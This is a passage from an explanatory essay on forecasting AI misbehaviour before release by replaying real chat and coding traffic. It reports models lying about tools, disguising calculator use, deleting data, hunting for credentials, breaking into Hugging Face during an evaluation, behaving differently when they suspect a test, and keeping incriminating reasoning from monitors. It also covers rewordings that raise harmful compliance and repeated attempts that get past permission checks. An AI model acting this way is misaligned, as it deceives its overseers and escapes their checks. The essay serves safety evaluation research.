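This sample can include a solicitor who pastes a clause of a lease into ChatGPT, but not one who attaches the whole lease. The test profile assigns each excluded kind of use a probability of zero, so the forecasts give no information about it. Williams and colleagues therefore say that their rates best represent the traffic that remains after filtering.

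The method also simulates only one answer per conversation. Unlike a session generated from a Cleanroom usage model, the conversation stops at the new model's answer, so the test doesn't show whether the user would have objected, asked again or acted on it. The earlier answers in each prefix come from the old model, so the new model never has to continue from its own mistakes. Williams and colleagues say simulating several turns brought no meaningful improvement in preliminary experiments, but they give no figures.

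A rate per answer also understates how often a whole conversation contains an error. The measured rate of fabricated facts for GPT-5.4 was 322 per 100,000 answers. If answers were independent, about 3.2 percent of ten-answer conversations would contain at least one fabricated fact.

### Did misbehaviour rise or fall as forecast?

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a kind of misbehaviour will become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared their predictions with those from OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", a set of real prompts on which earlier models had misbehaved. This baseline resembles fault-finding testing and covers only nine of the categories of forbidden content.

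The measured rates in these nine categories changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases across three model changes (GPT-5 to 5.1, 5.1 to 5.2, and 5.2 to 5.4). Simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those cases, and the difficult prompts did so in 7. Across all 20 categories, simulation was right in 84 percent of cases with changes this large. For smaller changes, both methods did little better than guessing, with simulation right in 8 of 14 cases and the difficult prompts in 9.

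Summaries of the study sometimes describe the result of 12 in 13, or 92 percent, too broadly. A forum announcement with the same title as the paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, presents it as a finding about GPT-5.4, which accounts for only four of the 13 cases. Simulation was right in all four of those, and the difficult prompts were right in two. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* gives the result immediately after mentioning the 20 categories.

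Three of the baseline's six misses also came from one category, extremism. No model failed the difficult prompts about extremism, so the baseline predicted no change at all three releases, and Williams and colleagues counted each of these ties as wrong. Without the extremism cases, simulation was right in 9 of 10 and the difficult prompts in 7 of 10. The ties show a real weakness in a fixed set of prompts, which gives no further information once every model passes it. But including them overstates the difference in accuracy on the other categories.

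A manager deciding on a release can't know in advance which rates will change by 1.5 times, because she has only the forecasts. Going by the rounded rates in the paper's appendix, 12 of the 27 forecasts for these categories predicted a change of at least 1.5 times. Ten of the 12 predicted the right direction, and in seven the real rate changed by at least 1.5 times. A forecast of a large change was therefore worth investigating, though the real change was often smaller.

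### How close were the forecast rates?

Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first forecasts for GPT-5.4 on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. After the release, they made the simulation more realistic, registered new forecasts on April 20, and first looked at the measured outcomes on April 21. They therefore made the April forecasts without seeing the outcomes, but someone deciding whether to release the model would have had only the March forecasts.

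These are some of the final figures, per 100,000 answers. The GPT-5.2 column shows what a forecaster would have predicted by assuming no change.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, measured | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Concealed uncertainty | 244.0 | 339.0 | 246.8 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
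| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |

The measured rate of lying about tools more than tripled, and simulation predicted almost all of the increase. The worst forecast was for calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The forecast was 21 times too low. It predicted that GPT-5.4's rate would be well below GPT-5.2's, but the real rate was more than three times GPT-5.2's. Williams and colleagues say that errors of this size limit how far anyone can rely on the current method.

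OpenAI reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across all the forecasts, including those made after the fact for earlier models. If the true rate were 10 in 100,000, a forecast with that error would be about 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. Williams and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and measured rates on a logarithmic scale. Even a crude forecast will correlate well, though, because some behaviours are a hundred times as common as others in every model. For GPT-5.4 alone, the published rates give a correlation of about 0.88 for simulation and 0.87 for assuming that rates would not change.

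### The test against "no change"

Simulation did no better than this assumption in the test that the researchers had registered. They scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases. For rare behaviours, the score is approximately

p − θ × ln(p)

where p is the forecast rate and θ the measured rate. The score is lowest, and therefore best, when p equals θ. To compare simulation with the assumption of no change, one subtracts the second score from the first:

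(p − b) − θ × ln(p/b)

where b is the old model's rate. A negative result favours simulation. For lying about tools, in units of one per 100,000, this gives (198.2 − 65.0) − 206.8 × ln(198.2/65.0) = −97.4.

Simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but the 20 differences add up to +64.6, and a positive total counts against simulation. Fabricated facts contributed +99.6, calculator hacking +57.0 and lying about tools −97.4, while the other 17 categories added about +5. To test whether the total could be due to chance, the researchers recalculated it for every possible way of reversing the signs of the 20 differences. About 66 percent of these totals favoured simulation at least as much as the observed one, so p = 0.66.

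The result does not show that simulation forecasts better or worse overall. Common behaviours dominate the total, so leaving out fabricated facts alone would have reversed the sign of the result. Simulation came closer than the old rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the 9 that changed less. When little changes, the last measurement is hard to beat as a forecast because it contains no simulation error.

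Two mistakes also affected the registered comparison, and the researchers found both only after they had seen the outcomes. They had mistyped GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7, which made the assumption of no change look worse than it was. A programming error had likewise weakened the estimates from the difficult prompts. The paper gives the results at each stage:

| Forecasts | Better than no change | p | Better than difficult prompts | p |
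|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | 11 of 20 | 0.64 | 7 of 9 | 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | 12 of 20 | 0.20 | 8 of 9 | 0.006 |
| Final, after corrections | 11 of 20 | 0.66 | 6 of 9 | 0.047 |

Williams and colleagues warn that the final 0.047 is not a confirmatory result, since they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes. The difficult prompts were also a rather weak baseline for forecasting rates, because the researchers converted their scores to rates by fitting a two-parameter line to only three earlier models in each category.

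### Finding misbehaviour that nobody had listed

Williams and colleagues know of only one significant new misbehaviour that appeared in ChatGPT during these releases, calculator hacking, which began with GPT-5.1. They later ran the automated audit on a simulated deployment of GPT-5.1 and concluded that the audit would have revealed the behaviour before release. They call this limited evidence because it rests on one fairly common behaviour. The method could therefore have discovered calculator hacking in one model and still have badly underestimated its frequency in another.

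An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 after its release found no new behaviours. The researchers calculated how common a new behaviour could be and still go undetected. A behaviour that occurs in 2.86 of 100,000 answers would be expected to appear 20 times in the sample, with about a 0.5 percent chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one is at most 5 percent. But the calculation assumes that the audit always notices a behaviour that appears at least ten times, and one success with GPT-5.1 can't establish that.

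### Did changes in use cause the errors?

A forecast can be wrong because the simulated environment differs from the real product, or because the new model's users ask different things from the old model's users. Williams and colleagues separated these causes by replaying GPT-5.4's own traffic to GPT-5.4. The forecast error is then a product of two ratios:

forecast ÷ real rate = (rate on old prefixes ÷ rate on new prefixes) × (rate on new prefixes ÷ real rate)

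Suppose the new model misbehaves in 30 of 100,000 real answers. In simulation, it misbehaves in 10 of 100,000 when testers replay its own prefixes and in 8 when they replay the old model's. The difference between the simulated and real environments makes the forecast too low by a factor of 3, and the change in prefixes by a further factor of 1.25, for a total of 3.75. If replaying the old prefixes had given 20 instead of 8, the two errors would have partly cancelled, and the forecast would have been too low by a factor of only 1.5.

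For GPT-5.4, the simulated environment accounted for most of the largest errors. The researchers estimate that with a perfect simulation, no category's forecast would have been off by more than a factor of about 2.5, and the forecast for calculator hacking would have been at least 14 per 100,000 instead of 1.7. They suspect the main cause was that the test generated answers with different software from the live product, which they say they have since fixed. Everett named two difficulties, the usage profile and the test environment. The environment was the larger one here, although a general-purpose model seems to make the profile harder to get right.

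That finding applies to successive versions of the same chat product, released over a few months. Williams and colleagues say it should not be taken as evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. If OpenAI gave ChatGPT a new tool, the old prefixes would contain no requests written with that tool in mind, just as Ariane 4's flights never reached Ariane 5's velocities.

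### How quickly does chat traffic go out of date?

The GPT-5.2 conversations ran from mid-December until 40 days before the measurement of GPT-5.4 began. Williams and colleagues had chosen a long period to cover more kinds of use and reduce seasonal effects, but they later suspected that the most recent traffic would have been better.

In the weekly records for each model, the rate of misbehaviour in the typical category varied more from week to week under the same model than it did between one model and the next. The change between models was larger only in the categories that varied most. A forecast based on one month's conversations could therefore be noticeably wrong even if the model stayed the same.

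The weekly rates measure drift in what people ask only indirectly, because OpenAI also changed its standing instructions to the models and made other adjustments during these periods. A rate could therefore change even if users behaved as before. The researchers left out GPT-5.4 because two weeks of data were too few. They could have measured drift in use directly by replaying prefixes from different weeks to the same model in the same environment.

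### Replaying the work of coding agents

To replay a conversation with a chatbot that answers from its training, testers need only the conversation. A coding agent also reads files, runs programs and contacts other computers, and a single task may involve hundreds of such steps. Testers often cannot rebuild the exact state of all those systems, and letting an unreleased model act on the real ones could cause the harm they want to forecast.

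Williams and colleagues therefore had a second language model invent the tools' responses. They tried this on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI's own employees had given to Codex, all from traffic for which they still had the complete state of the code. They gave the simulator four aids:

- the original conversation, so that it could return the same result for the same action
- a copy of the code as it stood at the time, in which it could run commands
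- a database of past tool calls and their results
- read-only access to network services

To measure realism, they showed a judge, GPT-5.4, the real and simulated endings of a task and asked which was real. Without the aids, the judge mistook the simulated ending for the real one 11.6 percent of the time. With all four, it did so 49.5 percent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing, though a better judge might still tell the endings apart. More useful evidence comes from replaying GPT-5.4's traffic to GPT-5.4 itself, which gave rates of misbehaviour similar to those in the real traffic.

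OpenAI has used such simulations in its release decisions. The *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 was slightly more misaligned than GPT-5.4 on replayed coding tasks, though nearly all the additional cases were low severity. It describes the method's chat forecasts as experimental and sometimes significantly biased.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reported results for 54,218 internal Codex tasks. A monitor flagged severe misbehaviour, such as deleting data without approval, in 34 of Astra's runs (0.063 percent) and 73 runs by its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol (0.135 percent). The difference is unlikely to be due to chance. However, Astra was flagged more often for searching for credentials.

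The simulation was also less convincing than the earlier one, since the judge mistook Astra's simulated run for the real one only 42.6 percent of the time. The monitor relied on the models' written reasoning, and OpenAI reports that Astra's reasoning is less likely than earlier models' to contain incriminating information. The monitor may therefore miss more of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's. Unlike a constant bias, this difference would not cancel out when the two models are compared, so Astra's real advantage could be smaller than the flags suggest.

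### Do models recognise replayed traffic as a test?

Unlike a telephone exchange, which routes test calls and customer calls the same way, a language model may infer from the wording of a request that someone is testing it and behave differently. To measure how often this might happen with GPT-5.2, Williams and colleagues asked a separate copy of the model whether each conversation was real use or a test. They also searched GPT-5.2's reasoning for statements that it was undergoing an alignment test and for reasoning about how someone might grade or oversee it.

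| Source of conversations | Classified as a test when asked (%) | Reasoning mentions an alignment test (%) | Reasoning about oversight (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real traffic | 5.38 | 0.018 | 0.12 |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12 | 0.007 | 0.076 |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99 | 26.80 | 61.87 |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100.00 | 1.20 | 76.03 |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100.00 | 0 | 29.06 |
| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93 | 0 | 1.46 |

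The model recognized ordinary tests mainly by their format, such as exam-style questions. The 5 percent of real conversations that it mistook for tests came mostly from users trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork. Replayed prefixes keep the untidiness of real requests, and on this measure they were almost indistinguishable from real conversations.

References to alignment tests appeared about 2.6 times as often in real traffic as in simulated traffic. A reply in the comments on the forum version of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests this may be because models tend to suspect a test when a tool returns an error or a file changes unexpectedly, and such accidents are rarer in a simulation that does not reproduce the tools.

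The close match has not held for Astra's coding work. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6 percent of simulated Codex tasks and Sol's in 2.8 percent, compared with 0.76 percent in the original traffic. OpenAI points out that several models produced the original traffic, so 0.76 percent is not Astra's own rate in real use, and it considers the judge's 42.6 percent a better guide. Among tasks in which neither model showed such awareness, Astra still had about 57 percent fewer severe flags than Sol, though this check can detect only suspicions that a model writes down.

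Even so, simulation seems to arouse less suspicion than tests built by hand. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, found that Astra's reasoning mentioned evaluation in 41.1 percent of samples from Apollo's own test environments, at a high reasoning setting. The figure for simulation was 9.6 percent, though the tasks differ too much for an exact comparison. Even 9.6 percent is high enough to matter for a release decision, because about one forecast run in ten may show how Astra behaves when it suspects a test.

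### Can outsiders do the same with public conversations?

Outside evaluators don't have a developer's traffic, so they need a substitute. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, tried WildChat, a public collection of about a million conversations. Its compilers gathered the conversations between April 2023 and May 2024 by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to the release of their chats.

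Sheahan and Carroll, who work at OpenAI, sampled about 100,000 of these conversations and replaced the last answer in each with one from a newer model. For five OpenAI models, they compared the resulting rates of 19 categories of misbehaviour with those in ChatGPT's own traffic. The forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate 95 percent of the time. If the forecast is 10 per 100,000, the real rate could be between about 1 and 110. That range is too wide to check a precise target, but the forecasts can still separate common behaviours from rare ones because the real rates spanned four orders of magnitude.

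Williams and colleagues compared the two sources of prefixes for three of the models. The average error was a factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9 percent of comparisons, where guessing would give 50 percent. Conversations two to three years old are evidently better than no profile, as Musa said of profiles with errors, but an evaluator using them to compare two similar models would often get the order wrong.

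WildChat did much worse on six categories that Sheahan and Carroll associate with agents, which carry out longer tasks with tools. These include lying about tools, calculator hacking and false claims of finished work. Sheahan and Carroll report raw errors about 37 times as large as in the other categories. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times for all eight misalignment categories, which include these six. A few extreme ratios may explain the difference. For example, if a behaviour occurs 35 times in 100,000 real answers and once in the WildChat sample, the raw error is 35 times. The exact multiple is therefore doubtful, but the weakness is easy to understand, because about two thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages and 3 percent were only a greeting.

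Outside evaluators also can't see the models' full reasoning, which the graders use to detect deception. Without it, the average error for the misalignment categories rose from a factor of 3.6 to 4.0. For concealed uncertainty, the error grew about threefold, presumably because graders can seldom tell from the answer alone how sure the model was.

WildChat is publicly available, so researchers can use it to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 of its prompts to 15 models from four companies and used GPT-5.4 to flag any answer it judged misaligned. Eleven of the models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that generates artificial conversations, and the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of these models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both rankings may mostly reflect how often a model makes ordinary mistakes,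 which would make their agreement weaker evidence about rare and serious misbehaviour. They also acknowledge that GPT-5.4 may favour other OpenAI models. Using o3 as the judge instead changed the ranking very little, but o3 is also an OpenAI model and could share the same preference.

The blogger thezvi, reviewing another OpenAI system card in *GPT-5.6*, welcomed the method's shift from difficult prompts to real traffic because typical performance matters more for most forbidden content. But the accuracy figures come from OpenAI staff, and the traffic behind them is private. OpenAI's publications on the method describe no replication by another developer or an outside group. Williams and colleagues have asked other AI companies to measure how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour, which would show whether WildChat works only for the company whose users wrote it.

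## Which failures would a sample of past use still miss?

A developer with complete logs and an exact copy of its product could replay last month's conversations and accurately estimate how often a new model will fail on them. The estimate could still miss five kinds of failure: those too rare to appear in the sample, those attackers search for, those in uses nobody has tried yet, those that build up during an agent's long task, and those a model avoids when it suspects a test.

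### Failures too rare to sample

Sheahan and Carroll replayed about 100,000 public conversations for each model. A behaviour that never appears in a sample of that size could still have a true rate of about 0.003 percent, which would be 300 events a day on a service that handles 10 million conversations a day. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The same service would produce it about once a day, but a simulation of 1 million conversations has only about a 10 percent chance of including it. Testers would have to replay about 30 million conversations to have a 95 percent chance of seeing it.

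Extrapolation offers a way round this. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the fact that a model can answer the same query differently each time. Sampling many answers to a query gives an estimate of the probability that it produces a given behaviour, called its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses in a single test might still produce harmful instructions once in 10,000 tries.

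Much of the risk comes from the few queries with the highest elicitation probabilities. Among 100 queries, a tester can expect about one from the top 1 percent, and among 100,000 queries, about one from the top 0.001 percent. Jones and his co-authors, most of them at Anthropic, forecast how dangerous those extreme queries will be:

1. Draw the test queries from the distribution expected in use, and estimate the elicitation probability p of each.
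2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. Fit a straight line.
4. Extend the line to a share of 1/n, where n is the number of queries expected in use, and convert the score back into a probability.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three shapes, and the method assumes the one called the Gumbel distribution. In practice, this means that each tenfold increase in the number of queries multiplies ln p by the same factor. Suppose the most dangerous of 100 queries has an elicitation probability of 10^−4, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10^−3. The exponent has shrunk by a factor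 of 0.75, so the forecast continues:

| Number of queries | Exponent | Highest elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | −4 | 0.0001 |
| 1,000 (measured) | −3 | 0.001 |
| 10,000 | −2.25 | 0.0056 |
| 100,000 | −1.69 | 0.021 |
| 1,000,000 | −1.27 | 0.054 |

A forecast from 1,000 queries to a million depends heavily on a few measurements. If the most dangerous of the 1,000 queries had a probability of 0.0005 instead of 0.001, the forecast would fall from 0.054 to 0.014.

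To test the method, the researchers had a version of Claude write 100,000 queries asking for instructions for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then used 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. About 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. A simpler method that fitted a curve to all the queries instead of only the most dangerous ones had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. It also underestimated the risk 72 percent of the time, compared with 34 percent for the extrapolation method.

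Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence containing the instructions, which is quick to compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 queries and looked for a telltale keyword. Their forecasts of whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed one half were correct in 75 percent of cases. The method also worked for a set of multiple-choice questions about misaligned actions, such as avoiding shutdown, where the average error in the highest probability was 0.05.

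Jones and colleagues assume that test queries come from the same distribution as queries in use, and they never extrapolated over more than three orders of magnitude. Going from 1,000 test queries to 10 million conversations a day means extrapolating over four. They expect the trend to continue but lacked the resources to check. Such forecasts can be unreliable. Musa's two growth models gave similar results for the first 20 failures but then differed by a factor of three on when testing could stop.

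The line also describes only failures whose probability changes gradually from one query to the next. Suppose one query in a million contains a particular file format that always makes the model leak private data. The ten most dangerous of 1,000 test queries would show no sign of this. The method therefore works best for behaviours like harmful advice, which many queries each have a small chance of producing, and worst for faults with a single rare trigger, like some of those in Adams's data.

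### Attackers

The forecasts also assume that attackers do not change their queries after seeing what works. But when a provider blocks one wording, attackers try others, so the frequency of each attack depends on the defences in place. A profile measured before the defences change therefore does not describe use afterwards.

An attacker can succeed far more often by repeating a request. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, put 313 harmful requests to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests when it gave only its single most likely answer, and complied at least once with 74 percent when it gave 10,000 sampled answers to each.

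Another model then reworded each request 25 times, without trying to trick the target. Qwen2.5-7B answered one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes roughly twice in 10,000 tries, but it answered the most effective rewording 45 percent of the time. An attacker would need about 5,000 attempts on average with the original wording and about two with the new one.

Counting attempts fits an idea from the early 1990s. Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, wanted to measure how well a system resists attack in use. The rankings of the time, such as the levels in the American government's "Orange Book", reflected the safeguards that designers had built in. A system could have a higher level than another without being harder to break into. They therefore looked for a security equivalent of each term in reliability:

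| Reliability | Security |
|---|---|
| The users' demands | Ordinary use together with the actions of attackers |
| Fault | Vulnerability |
| Failure | Security breach |
| Running time or number of demands | Effort spent by attackers |
| Mean time to the next failure | Mean effort to the next breach |
| Probability of running for a stated period without failure | Probability of resisting an attack of a stated effort |

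They chose effort because time does not measure how hard attackers are trying. A system that nobody attacks can run for years without a breach, and an attacker who has spent months studying another copy can break in within seconds. Effort includes money, time and skill. It also covers cases such as bribing an employee, where the size of the bribe affects the chance of success but elapsed time does not.

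An owner who wants to predict the number of breaches in a year also needs to know how much effort attackers will spend. Littlewood and colleagues deliberately left this out because it depends on who wants to attack the system and why. They regarded resistance to a given amount of effort as a property of the system itself.

Researchers who proposed measuring operational security described their proposal as tentative. They suggested starting with systems that had modest security requirements, because only those would suffer enough breaches to study. *On measurement of operational security* (Brocklehurst, Littlewood and colleagues) reports a pilot experiment on whether researchers could collect the necessary data. *Towards operational measures of computer security* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1995) reports two later experiments on measuring the effort and reward involved in an attack.

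Effort is hard to use as a unit for language models because attackers share what they learn. The first person to find a rewording that works might need thousands of attempts, but anyone who reads about it needs about two. A measurement of effort is therefore valid only for attackers with a stated amount of knowledge.

Zhao avoids the problem by leaving security out of the reliability claim, which covers failures under an expected pattern of use. A security claim concerns threats and needs adversarial testing and worst-case reasoning. Counting harmful outputs as failures can contribute evidence about safety and security, but a low average rate does not establish either. Replayed traffic is still somewhat useful because it includes whatever attacks users have already tried. A company buying a model needs to know both how often the model fails in ordinary conversations and how much effort a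 skilled attacker needs to make it fail.

### Uses that a better model attracts

People bring new tasks to a model when they find that it can do them. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) tracked conversations with Bing Copilot, Microsoft's chat assistant, and in the public WildChat collection. On Bing Copilot, the number of messages a user sent per conversation and their complexity each rose about 1.5-fold, and users increasingly attempted more complex tasks. These trends appeared only occasionally in WildChat, though the share of its conversations devoted to gathering information fell from 22.7 to 11.3 percent. The changes on Bing Copilot were gradual, so they are evidence that use drifts, but not that a new model caused the drift.

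WildChat's users could choose GPT-3.5 from the start but GPT-4 only from October 2023, which created a natural experiment on how a new model changes use. *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026) compared how people who tried both models used them, and suggests that switching may make users start exploring again. *State of AI* (2026) studied 100 trillion tokens (the short pieces of text that models process) on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. It reports that users whose needs match a model early on tend to stay with it. A new model could therefore attract a lasting group of users whose tasks hardly appeared in earlier logs.

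Other evidence suggests more stability. *A Year in LLM Serving* (2026) reports that the length of users' inputs stayed fairly stable over a year, even though the most-used models changed substantially. But a request for a birthday poem can be as long as a request for a drug dose, so stable lengths are weak evidence of stable tasks. The GPT-5 series gives stronger evidence. When OpenAI replayed old and new conversations to GPT-5.4, the change in conversations alone would not have made any forecast wrong by more than a factor of about 2.5.

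Ordinary drift can also matter less than it appears to. Suppose information gathering falls from 22.7 to 11.3 percent of use, as in WildChat, and the other tasks keep the same proportions to one another. Each of those tasks becomes about 1.15 times as common (88.7/77.3), so the overall failure rate can rise to at most about 1.15 times its earlier value.

A sample of past use can miss even frequent failures if they occur in a new kind of use. Suppose a model gains the ability to operate a bank account, and one conversation in 10,000 uses it. If the model makes a serious mistake in a tenth of these conversations, a service with 10 million conversations a day will have 100 such mistakes a day. Replaying millions of old conversations would not reveal any of them. Williams and colleagues mention other causes of change, including new applications, world events and the seasons. A new privacy rule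 can also affect the forecast if it changes which conversations the developer is allowed to replay.

The objection is therefore weak for a small update to a chat assistant and strong for a release that gives the model new tools or lets it do a new kind of job.

### Agents

Operators normally reset a reactor protection system after each trip, but an agent's next step starts with the files it has already edited, the messages it has sent and the settings it has changed. If a coding agent changes a configuration file at the fifth step of a task, every later step runs with the changed file, and later tasks may too.

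Zhao therefore regards agents as a separate research problem. A demand may have to be a whole mission, with rules for when it ends and what the testers reset afterwards. Other people and programs can change the agent's surroundings at any time. The oracle has to check each action, because an agent can reach the right result after deleting something it should have kept.

Small risks also add up over long tasks. If each step has one chance in 100,000 of causing serious damage, a 200-step task has about one chance in 500 of causing it. A replay tests the new agent only on the steps after the recorded prefix, so it cannot show whether that agent would have got into worse trouble earlier.

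Agents also act before any customer uses them. During training and evaluation they work on tasks the developer chose, often for their difficulty, and a profile of customers' demands does not include these tasks. OpenAI later reported that in July 2026 its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity evaluation. A perfect forecast of failures among ChatGPT's users would not have covered this break-in.

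One reasonable answer is for the developer to draw up a separate profile for each setting. OpenAI did something similar when it simulated its own employees' coding tasks. Evaluations could have a profile too, since the developer knows exactly which tasks it sets. Training is harder because the model keeps changing, so there is no fixed version to make a reliability claim about. But the developer controls the computers and can record every action, so it can look for failures directly instead of estimating their frequency from a sample.

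### Models that suspect a test

Operational testing assumes that a system behaves the same way in testing as in use. A conventional program does, unless someone writes code to detect a test. A language model can fail at a different rate when it detects signs of a test.

The size of the error depends on how often it suspects a test in each setting. Suppose a model never fails when it suspects a test. If it does so in a share s of test runs and a share r of real conversations, then

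measured failure rate ÷ real failure rate = (1 − s) / (1 − r)

The error disappears if the model suspects a test equally often in testing and in real use. GPT-5.2 classified replayed and real chats as tests about equally often, and the ratio of the forecast failure rate to the real one is 1.003. For Astra's coding tasks, the share of tests the model suspected, s, was 9.6 percent. If the share for real use, r, were 0.76 percent, as in the original traffic, the ratio would be 0.91 and the forecast would be 9 percent too low. If the model suspects every test, as it may when a scenario is crudely staged, the ratio is zero, and the test would find no failures however often the model fails in real use.

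The formula assumes that a model's suspicion of being tested is unrelated to whether it would otherwise misbehave. Suppose an agent would delete data without permission in one task in 1,000, but not when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96 of every 1,000 tasks, and those always include the one where it would otherwise delete data, the testers will see no deletions.

When OpenAI simulates tools, the record of the original task helps the simulator give realistic responses, but Williams and colleagues note that this record is less useful when the new model takes a very different path. An agent that behaves unusually could therefore get the least realistic responses and suspect that they are simulated, in the cases where its behaviour matters most.

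A model that suspects a test may still behave as it otherwise would. Williams et al. had a monitor judge whether such suspicions affected GPT-5.2's decisions, and it found an effect less often in replayed conversations than in hand-built alignment tests. Replay is therefore the better of the two methods, though the model may still have suspicions that it never writes down.

### Weighting targeted tests back to real use

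Testers can concentrate on the areas where failures are most likely and then correct the estimate for that oversampling, as with the unusual demands in the earlier examples. Williams and colleagues suggest using this method to forecast very rare misbehaviour.

Angell and colleagues applied the idea to a model's answers. They altered the model's internal activity to make an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more readily. They sampled answers from this version and weighted each harmful answer by its probability under the real model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.

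Suppose the real model gives a harmful answer to a certain request once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives one half the time. Among 500 answers from the unsafe version, about 250 will be harmful. Each harmful answer is on average 5,000 times as likely under the unsafe version, so it counts as 1/5,000 of a failure, and the estimated failure rate for the real model is (250/5,000)/500 = 0.0001. A tester who sampled 500 answers from the real model would have only a 5 percent chance of seeing a harmful one.

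The researchers matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. They also used their estimates for 30 percent of 7,725 reworded requests to predict how dangerous the worst of the rest would be. The predictions were accurate, but this was a much easier task than forecasting for millions of users, because the second group was only 2.3 times as large as the first and a random split would usually put rewordings of the same request in both.

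This method needs access to the model's weights, so most outsiders cannot use it on commercial models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) presents one that needs only the model's answers. A computer converts random numbers into prompts, so that every prompt has a definite probability. The tester runs a batch, keeps the prompts with the most severe results (for example, the worst tenth), creates variations that are at least as bad, and repeats. If a fifth of the prompts reach the target severity after three rounds of keeping the worst tenth, the estimated probability of a result that severe is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.0002.

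They used it to measure excessively long answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and repetitive answers from the ten open ones. The estimates changed substantially when they generated the prompts differently, and they warn against treating the estimates as rates in real use. The method can measure a very rare event precisely, but only for the prompts it generates.

Targeting risky conversations helps less when testers find no failures. Suppose a classifier flags one conversation in 1,000 as risky, and a model passes 100,000 tests on flagged conversations and 100,000 on the others. At 10 million conversations a day, the flagged ones could produce about 0.3 failures a day and the rest about 300, so targeting has hardly changed the limit on total failures. To claim a lower rate, the tester needs a reason other than these tests to believe that the unflagged conversations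 are safe.

Weighting helps most with rare failures of a kind testers already know how to provoke. It can also show how many attempts an attacker needs with a given wording. It cannot help with new uses because, as Zhao points out, weights cannot replace observations from regions the tests leave out.

For agents, the weights for successive steps multiply. If the weight at each step varies independently with a standard deviation of 30 percent, the mean squared weight for 100 steps is 1.09^100, or about 5,500. Roughly 5,500 weighted tasks would then be as informative as one ordinary task. Weighting also doesn't correct for a model behaving differently when it suspects a test, since the tests measure only what the model does when it sees them.

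### Restricting what the system may do

A developer can make some failures impossible, or at least much harder, regardless of the operational profile. Zhao's billing assistant cannot change an account, so no prompt or attacker can make it transfer money. A developer can also have a general-purpose agent work on a copy of the files, without network access, and ask a person before it deletes anything.

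These restrictions help most with agents, because they limit the harm a bad sequence of actions can do. They also limit what a successful attacker gains and keep people from giving a model dangerous new jobs without the developer's knowledge. Since the restrictions are outside the model, they work whether or not it detects a test. They do much less against harmful text, such as wrong medical advice, and each one makes the system less useful for some legitimate task.

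Restrictions can fail too. Suppose an agent attempts a forbidden action in one task in 100,000, and a permission check misses one such attempt in 100. If the misses are independent of the attempts, a forbidden action succeeds once in 10 million tasks. That independence fails if the agent keeps trying until something works. If it made 100 different attempts, each with an independent 1 percent chance of getting through, at least one would succeed about 63 percent of the time. A developer should therefore block forbidden attempts and also stop the agent after the first few.

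### Releasing in stages

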